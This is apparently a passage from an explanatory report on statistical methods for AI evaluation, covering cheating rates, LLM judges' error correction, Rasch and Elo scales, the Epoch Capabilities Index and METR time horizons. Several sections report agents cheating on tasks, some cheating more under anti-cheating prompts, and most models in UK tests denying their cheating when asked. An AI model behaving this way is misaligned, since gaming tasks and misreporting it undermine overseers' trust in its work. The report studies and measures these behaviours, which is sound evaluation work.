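The percentages support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than Astra on these tasks, but smaller differences are less certain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 per cent lie just outside that interval, but those scores are uncertain too.

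Astra's 0.8 per cent cheating rate is an average that gives each scenario equal weight. A customer's jobs will have a different mix, so Astra may cheat on them at a different rate. Suppose a model cheats in 40 per cent of runs when it can edit the tests and in 5 per cent when it can't. Its average rate is 33 per cent on a set with 20 scenarios where it can edit the tests and 5 where it can't, but 12 per cent if those counts are swapped.

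Small changes of wording can matter even more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked an earlier Astra model to play chess in a test of "your ability" and left a chess engine within its reach. The model used the engine in 20 of 20 runs. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in 0 of 5. One could count the first 20 runs as cheating or as a fair reading of an unclear instruction, so their cheating rate could be either 100 per cent or zero. Explicit prohibitions don't always work so well. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under anti-cheating prompts.

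Cawley (2026) makes a further inference, from low stakes to high ones, in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It may well be correct. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a cheating rate on low-stakes tasks can't establish the inference alone. Someone would have to run the same models on high-stakes tasks and check whether the two sets of scores rise together.

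### These items, or items like them

A score on 25 scenarios can describe those scenarios or estimate what would happen on a wider population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes the two. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. Both terms refer to correct answers, but the same distinction applies to refusing, flattering or cheating.

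Let p_i be the chance that a model answers question i correctly. For a benchmark of n questions,

benchmark accuracy = (1/n) Σ p_i, summed over the n questions,

generalized accuracy = E[ p_i ], with question i drawn from the wider population.

An evaluator who runs every question K times can use the same average score to estimate both. The uncertainty differs, because the second estimate also depends on which questions happened to get into the benchmark. If W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which captures inconsistency on a single question, and V is the variance of p_i from question to question, then

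variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(nK),

variance for generalized accuracy = W/(nK) + V/n.

Take an invented benchmark of 200 questions. A model answers half of them correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time, so W = 0.17 and V = 0.04. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, with these standard errors in percentage points:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
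|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

More runs can make the error for benchmark accuracy as small as the evaluator wants, but the error for generalized accuracy never falls below 1.4 unless the evaluator adds questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains inconclusive. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, includes such pairs of models. It also warns about the common practice of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, which gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

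The difference is greatest when the situation alone determines the behaviour, as with the model that always refused one request in ten. If an agent always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24, its rate on the set is exactly 4 per cent. As an estimate for a wider population of scenarios, that figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the chance p that language model m answers question i correctly follows

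ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a_m − d_i.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each language model has its own fixed value a_m, while the difficulties d_i are random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Software finds the values of a_m and σ that best fit the right and wrong answers. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator converts a_m − d into a probability and averages it over the bell curve of difficulties. With a_m = 2 and σ = 2, the model answers a question of average difficulty correctly 88 per cent of the time, but its generalized accuracy is only about 78 per cent. Hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it, because no probability can exceed 1.

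Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The GLMM gave estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

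The fitted model also separates W from V, which a plain average can't do. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is valid. On the tables task, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the tables task, while repeating runs would improve it more for the arguments task. The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were, surprisingly, only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

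None of this fixes a badly chosen set of questions. If a developer picked items because they were easy to obtain, the method estimates performance only on more items like those. Scenarios that share an environment are also less informative than the same number of unrelated ones. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by giving each of nine subtests its own random effect, in addition to one for each of 428 items. An analyst could likewise give each of Gray Swan's 11 environments its own random effect.

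### When nothing happens

Some behaviours are so rare that a test may not produce a single case. If the behaviour has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

After 300 trials with no incidents, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 incidents a day for a service with a million conversations a day. The upper bound on the rate after n clean trials is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. This approximation is inaccurate for very small n. The exact bound for Hoang's 0 of 5 is 45 per cent, still well below the 20 of 20 under the original prompt.

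The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator gets 300 outputs by running five prompts 60 times each, and whether the model misbehaves depends only on the prompt, there are effectively five trials and the upper bound is 45 per cent again. The bound also rises if the judge misses cases. If it catches only half of the real ones, 300 independent outputs without a flag give an upper bound of about 2 per cent.

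### Correcting for the judge

A judge has two error rates. Its *sensitivity* is the share of outputs with the behaviour that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

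true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 flags 8 per cent of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5 per cent. In 1,000 outputs, the judge catches about 32 of the 35 real cases and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 965. More than half of its flags are therefore wrong, even though both of its error rates seem low.

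When the behaviour is rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the evaluator had estimated 0.95 from 200 clean outputs, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.92 to 0.98. At 0.92 the corrected rate is zero, and at 0.98 it is 6.8 per cent. With specificity at 0.95, an observed rate of 4 per cent would give a corrected rate below zero, a sign that the specificity is wrong for this data or that random error is larger than the signal. If sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, the judge is barely better than chance, and the formula magnifies every small error because it divides by a number close to zero.

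A single correction also fails when the judge's error rates vary with the material. Suppose two models both misbehave in 3.5 per cent of outputs, but the second writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge will flag about 12.8 per cent of the second model's outputs. Correcting that figure with the first model's specificity gives 9.2 per cent, which makes the second model seem to misbehave more than twice as often as the first.

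*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. Ashwin and colleagues had language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that sociologists had drawn up. In ten of the categories, the errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. For low educational ambition, the errors were 48 per cent more negative for refugees than for hosts, enough to reverse the apparent relationship between the groups. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' labels had biased errors in only one category, so the labels themselves were learnable.

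Evaluators can avoid assuming constant error rates by having people label a random sample of the same outputs. They take the judge's average over all outputs and add the average difference, human minus judge, on the sample. Suppose the judge flags 8 per cent of all outputs, and on a sample of 500 it flags 42 where people flag 20. The judge's rate on the sample is 4.4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 3.6 per cent. This is a basic form of prediction-powered inference, which the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses to correct judges' scores. The paper cites evidence that the method performs poorly with very few labelled examples. Evaluators who compare models need a labelled sample from each one, and any mistakes in the human labels will affect the estimates.

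Long records of agents' work are especially hard to judge. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes HackBench, a test from Meta in which models look for the cheating commands in 169 agent logs. A log has 264 commands on average, and typically just one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cheats found. It is too coarse for the correction formula because the same F1 can come from many false alarms or many misses, and models on HackBench made both kinds of error.

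Another way to reduce the problem is to plant loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does. The resulting rate doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the log, but it covers only the planted loopholes, so an agent that cheats in another way could go uncounted.

### Where raters set the bar

Sensitivity and specificity depend on a correct label for each output, which is hard to establish for something as contested as hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, instead use a Rasch model to put human and model raters on one scale. The Rasch model separately estimates how hateful each comment is, how demanding each question is and each rater's threshold for flagging a comment. They call this threshold *severity*, which can mislead because a rater with high severity flags fewer comments.

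Sachdeva and Boudol used an existing collection of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is negative to whether it calls for genocide. They gave the same questions to nine language models. All nine had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Across a larger group of 33 models, severity tended to rise with general capability (a correlation of 0.52). A team that upgrades its judge might therefore see the hate-speech rate fall even though the texts haven't changed.

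No single adjustment would make these judges' ratings match people's. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Their threshold for rating a comment as hateful also depended on the group it targeted, with a statistically significant shift in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and they generally had a higher one for comments about gay people. For four of the less capable models, reversing the order of the questions also cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84.

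A conventional agreement score could miss much of this. The models agreed well with each other on the violence question (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect), yet the steps of their five-point answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more of the property. The study covers one subject, mostly in English, with one rating per model and comment. Because it uses human ratings as the reference, it shows that models and people apply different thresholds, but not which threshold is right.

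### Correct labels for the wrong reasons

Pita argues that even if a judge agreed with careful human raters on every example, this would only make it reliable, because it might be responding to some feature that usually accompanies the construct. Pita cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models had learned to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words. On examples built to make that rule fail, they scored below 10 per cent, where guessing would have given 50.

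Human raters can rely on the same misleading cues as models. In another of Pita's cases, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the raters took negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

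A judge's shortcut doesn't distort a rate as long as the feature it relies on and the behaviour occur together, but it can when a new model shows one without the other. For example, a judge that detects cheating mainly from an agent's admission in its final message could do very well on agents that admit it and miss nearly every case from agents that don't. This is a realistic worry, since Constantin reports that most of the models in the UK tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

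Pita's remedy, *grain calibration*, splits the construct into the parts that its theory requires. The judge assesses each part separately and quotes the passage that supports its answer, and an explicit rule combines the answers into a label. If the construct is cheating, the parts might be whether the agent changed the scoring code, whether the instructions allowed it, and whether the change raised the score. When a label is wrong, the evaluator can see which part failed. The judge can still take a shortcut on an individual part, and quoting a passage doesn't prove that the judge based its answer on it. But it is easier to write test cases for "did the agent change the scoring code?" than for "did the agent cheat?", so any remaining shortcuts should be easier to find.

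## Log-odds as a unit of ability

A fall in refusals from 12 to 11 per cent and a fall from 2 to 1 per cent are both one percentage point, but the second is about seven times as large when measured in *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. The first fall lowers the log-odds by 0.10 and the second by 0.70. This comparison is useful only if equal steps in log-odds match equal steps in the property of interest. People who rate chess players and school pupils worked on that problem for decades before AI evaluators did.

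### Ratings from wins and losses

Suppose every player has a positive strength s, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. The odds that A wins are s_A/s_B, so doubling A's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. With S = 400 · log10(s),

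P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 200 gives 76 per cent and a lead of 400 gives 91. One unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave them unchanged.

After each game, a player's rating moves by a constant times the gap between the actual result and the expected one. If the constant is 20, a player with a 64 per cent chance of winning gains 7.2 points for a win and drops 12.8 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle where the predicted and actual win rates agree.

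Game results can contradict the formula. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, because log-odds add. If predictions like this hold for players at every level, a 100-point lead gives the same odds of winning at the bottom of the table as at the top. Refusal rates had no such check on whether steps are equal. The formula's predictions fail in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can still beat A. The formula also can't give a chess program a finite rating from its games against people if it wins them all, because no finite lead makes a win certain.

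### Votes on chatbot answers

Preference arenas such as LMArena apply the same mathematics to chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A 100-point lead means that visitors who choose between the two models prefer the leader's answer about 64 per cent of the time. The ratings reflect the preferences of the site's visitors on prompts they chose to write, and a wrong answer can win if it reads better than a right one.

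Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers regardless of content, so some leaderboards publish rankings that adjust for style. Tone probably matters too, because readers in Rehani and colleagues' study thought more highly of chatbots that seemed excited to them. People who recognise a model by its style can also deliberately vote for it.

A developer can raise its published rating without improving its model by privately entering several versions and publishing only the highest rating. If it enters ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average.

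### Test questions as opponents

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in 1960 that has the same form as Elo's, with questions in place of opponents. Sachdeva and Boudol used a version of it for raters. If a system has ability θ and a question has difficulty d,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ)),

and the log-odds of a correct answer are simply θ − d. Ability here is a *latent variable*, a quantity that an analyst infers from a pattern of results by means of a statistical model. The assumed curve that relates it to the probability of success is the *link function*, here the S-shaped logistic curve, written σ.

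The table shows what happens to three questions when ability rises from 0 to 1.

| Difficulty of the question | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1 | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 1 |

A one-unit rise in ability on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.72, on every question, although the gain in percentage points varies. The factor is the same because the question's difficulty cancels out when we subtract the log-odds before the rise from the log-odds after it.

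The same cancellation lets us compare two systems without knowing how hard the questions are. Take a question that exactly one of A and B gets right. The odds that A was the one are

e^(θ_A − d) / e^(θ_B − d) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

This is Bradley and Terry's formula with strength s = e^θ. It also lets evaluators test whether a single gap in ability describes systems A and B. Suppose A wins by 2 to 1 on the questions in the easy half of a benchmark that exactly one system answers correctly. It should also win by about 2 to 1 on such questions in the hard half. If it wins by 5 to 1 there, no single gap describes the two systems.

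Under the Rasch model, log-odds nearly meet the requirements for a formal unit. A logit has a definite size, evaluators can check whether steps are equal, and a laboratory that draws different questions from the same pool should find the same gap between two systems. Only the zero point is arbitrary. But the unit measures success at answering questions like those in the pool. A system with twice the odds of solving maths problems isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics, and the Rasch model provides no way to convert odds of success into amounts of mathematical ability.

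### Tests with different slopes

Most collections of questions fail the Rasch model because some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds a *discrimination* α, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

log-odds of a correct answer = α(θ − d).

A one-unit increase in ability now adds α, the question's slope, to the log-odds, so the amount depends on the question. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a real example with whole benchmarks. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but different slopes.

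| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Odds multiply by | 2.2 | 8.2 |

A ten-point difference in ability corresponds to more than twice as many logits on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is also harder than WeirdML for the weaker system and easier for the stronger one. A given difference in ability therefore no longer implies the same change in odds on every test. A benchmark's slope depends partly on how its developer built it. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range of ability, while a wide spread of difficulty makes it less sensitive over a wider range.

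The two-parameter model keeps a weaker form of equal steps. Within any one test, equal steps in ability add equal amounts of log-odds, because α stays the same. The ratio between two gaps should therefore be the same on every test. Epoch AI's published scores on two maths benchmarks allow a rough check. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and GPT-5 scored 38, 77 and 91 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, which gives gaps of 1.7 and 1.1 logits. On the much harder FrontierMath they scored 6, 11 and 27 per cent, which gives gaps of 0.7 and 1.1 logits. The first gap is larger than the second on OTIS but smaller on FrontierMath. Three noisy pairs of scores can't refute the model, but a larger comparison could.

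### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind began with Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who applied the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks. They wanted to compare AI models over longer periods than any single benchmark allows, since most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

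score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and took the other results from outside sources, which often used different set-ups for different models. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their software started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

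Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. To get a single answer, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

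Changing the scale moved GPT-5's score from about 2.7 to 150, though the model stayed the same. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, ratios are meaningful only for the gaps between scores, not for the scores themselves. On the first scale, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that ratio stays the same whatever zero and step size we choose.

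Epoch AI now fits the formula with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each quantity, and publishes the average of that range. A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. The two anchor models' scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so the order of the two models was uncertain.

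Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers around 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and has too few links to Epoch's data for the two sets of scores to be compared directly. Globaia notes that METR, an outside evaluator, used Anthropic's version for the benchmark trend in its November 2026 assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating.

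### Where the intervals come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. It also says that the slope of a trend means nothing on its own, although a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

The logistic curve determines which steps in capability count as equal, and Epoch chose the curve in advance. On a logistic curve, a rise from 80 to 90 per cent is 0.81 logits and a rise from 50 to 60 is 0.41, so the first represents twice as much capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0 and 100 per cent, the two rises would represent the same amount. When Ho and colleagues tried the straight line, it explained 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 for the logistic curve, and the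 two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. Their data therefore give little reason to prefer either set of intervals.

We can also stretch the capability scale in any way that keeps scores in the same order, as long as we change the link function to match. Ho and colleagues found that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and noted that many people had found the later jump less impressive. The table shows the scores from that analysis alongside two other scales.

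| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| L = ln C | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| M = −1/C | −0.99 | −0.62 | −0.38 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The second jump is larger on the first scale, about equal on the second and smaller on the third, but all three scales predict identical scores for each of these models on every benchmark. With L, for example, the formula becomes score = σ(α(e^L − D)), which looks less natural but would fit any benchmark results as well as the original. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether the public or the index was right about GPT-5.

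An advocate of the index could reply that the simplest formula deserves some preference, and that another S-shaped curve would probably leave the broad trend much the same. That seems fair as long as all the tests share the new curve. It is more doubtful that they share any curve, even allowing for a shift and a stretch. If they do, the pattern of scores across many overlapping tests can in principle determine the intervals on the capability scale, much as gas volumes did in Luce and Tukey's approach. If each test can have its own rising curve, any relabelling of capability that keeps the order fits the data equally well. Psychometric methods for that case, such as Mokken scaling, produce only a ranking.

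There are good reasons to doubt that the curves match. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark have difficulty −3 and the other half +3, and each question follows the Rasch model perfectly. A system that improves from −1 to 1 raises its average score only from 45 to 55 per cent, because it already answers most of the easy questions correctly and still fails most of the hard ones. An equal improvement from 2 to 4 raises the score from 63 to 87 per cent. The curve of average score against ability therefore has a flat stretch in the middle that no logistic curve can reproduce. Ho and colleagues fitted benchmark averages because many benchmarks lack results for individual questions, so their method does not rule out curves of this shape.

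### Joining old tests to new ones

No model gets an informative score on every test, because early models score near zero on recent benchmarks and recent models score near 100 per cent on old ones. To put all models on one scale, evaluators have to link the tests. They can include some old questions in the new test and assume that the questions' difficulty hasn't changed, or they can run some of the same models on both tests and assume that each model's ability is the same on both. The ECI uses the second method.

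Questions shared by both tests become unreliable if they leak into training data. Models then score higher on them, and an analyst who holds the old difficulties fixed will mistake the gain for greater ability. Models that take both tests cause problems when they score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one. In this invented example, four models are released a year apart, and only X and Y take both tests.

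| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | – |
| X | 90% | 5% |
| Y | 95% | 20% |
| Z | – | 80% |

On the old test, Y is 0.75 logits ahead of X. On the new test, Y is 1.56 logits ahead, so the new test's slope must be 2.1 times the old one's. Z is 2.77 logits ahead of Y on the new test. Dividing by 2.1 puts Z 1.3 logits ahead of Y on the old test's scale.

Suppose 4 per cent of the questions in the old test have wrong answer keys, so a perfect model would score 96 per cent. Y's score of 95 per cent is then almost perfect. Dividing the old scores by 0.96 before converting them to log-odds changes every step.

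| Step | If the old test's ceiling is 100% | If its ceiling is 96% |
|---|---|---|
| W to X | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| X to Y | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Y to Z | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Progress in the third year is slower than in the first year in the first column, but faster in the second column. A few faulty questions on a test that nobody uses any more cause this difference.

The ECI has links of this kind. In an early version of its data that Epoch AI published for three maths benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, the school maths test, and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82 and 92 per cent on GSM8K and between 1 and 7 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME. Other benchmarks partly connect the two. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faulty questions lower the ceiling on some benchmarks, and that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because most models score near the floor on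 them.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is an outside attempt to rebuild the index with more benchmarks and with human test-takers. Only 6 per cent of its score table was filled, partly because it treated each setting of a model as a separate test-taker. The eight benchmarks most specific to old-style question answering had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so its estimates of today's best models on those skills came from the researchers' assumptions. Its single-number version gave somewhat different scores from Epoch's because it used different benchmarks and treated model settings differently.

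Epoch AI's own scores also change over time. Epoch fits all its data together, so a new benchmark can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.9 in the early data and 140.6 in Epoch's September 2026 figures. This 5.7-point rise is more than a quarter of the gap between the two anchor models, though new results and changes of method may both have contributed to it.

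### Tests built around the models of the day

Developers design benchmarks to separate current and upcoming models, so the tests change along with the models, and the slope of log-odds against ECI changes too. On GSM8K, from 2021, LLaMA-7B (ECI 96) scored 11 per cent and GPT-4 (ECI 122) scored 90 per cent. On OTIS Mock AIME, from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) scored 7 per cent and o3 (ECI 144) scored 84 per cent. Both are rises of about 4.3 logits, but the first spanned 26 points of ECI and the second 14.

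If capability rose steadily, scores would climb faster on a steeper test. The fitted slopes are supposed to correct for this, but as the invented example showed, the correction depends on the exact shape of the curves where the tests overlap. If the correction is wrong, a change in the tests will look like a change in the rate of progress, which could hide a real acceleration or create a false one.

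The subjects of the tests also change. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Adding coding tests would therefore raise Claude models' scores in the index, and adding tests like GeoBench would lower them. In 2024, developers began to release *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and are strongest at maths and coding. If the new benchmarks of that period also focused more on maths and coding, some of the progress shown by the index would come from the choice of tests. One could defend this shift by saying that these skills matter more at higher levels of capability, but that is a judgement about what "capability" should mean.

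Ho and colleagues checked in two ways whether their results depend on the choice of benchmarks. First, they refitted the model 100 times on random selections of benchmarks. The median yearly gain in capability was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few odd tests, though the random selections would share any bias in the full set. Second, they compared benchmarks that the big developers report with ones that they don't. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but this difference could be due to chance.

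### Has progress sped up?

The main dispute about the index is whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that progress accelerated in April 2024, to 1.95 times its previous rate. However, in simulations where progress was steady, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

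Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter method, fitting eight kinds of trend to the data up to some date, from a straight line to curves that shoot up to infinity, and checking how well each predicted the following months. It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), an index built from individual maths questions, and an index from WeirdML. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

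Epoch suggests that WeirdML's rules may explain the exception, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also notes that there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. WeirdML also uses one set of tasks throughout, while the ECI and the maths index join older tests to newer ones. If those joins had created some of the acceleration, we would expect WeirdML to be the exception, but one exception with little early data is weak evidence. Epoch also warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in maths and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have trained models hardest.

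The ECI result depends heavily on the scale because the two speeds are measured on stretches of it that hardly overlap. The record-setting models without reasoning run from 126.2 to 137.6, and the reasoning models from 136.6 to 162.5. If we shrink every step above 137 to 6/14 of its size, the models keep their order, the predicted benchmark scores stay the same (with a matching change to the link function), and the two speeds become nearly equal. The ECI data alone can't rule out this rescaling. But someone who denies the acceleration has to accept that ten points above 137 represent only as much progress as about four points below it. The agreement of three measures makes that somewhat less plausible, though each of them also depends on a choice of scale.

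Some conclusions don't depend on the scale because they use only the models' order and release dates. For example, reasoning gave models a head start of five and a half months. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning passed it until GPT-4.5. Order and dates also show how far one developer is behind another. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and DeepSeek didn't release a model that scored clearly higher until V4 Flash 0731, almost a year later. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had come within a point of GPT-5 in April 2026, well inside the margin of error, so the lag was between eight and a half months and a year. Stretching the scale can't change these time gaps, although a refit with new data or a different link function might swap models with close scores.

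When one gap between models contains another, it is the larger gap on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is greater than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Predictions about named tests can also be checked whatever the size of an ECI point. For example, an evaluator can check a forecast that the ECI will reach 170 by converting it into expected scores on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI and comparing them with the actual scores.

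## Human working time as a unit of task difficulty

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This is easier to understand than a ten-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the benchmarks behind it. The time horizon is the most developed attempt to measure AI capability in an everyday unit, and METR has published enough about the measure's errors to show where it is reliable.

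### From timed tasks to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take people a few seconds, such as completing a word of code. Another 157 cover most of the range from a minute to 16 hours, and include looking up a fact, writing code for a graphics chip and setting up a web server. The last five are engineering problems from machine-learning research. Every task is self-contained, and software can check the result.

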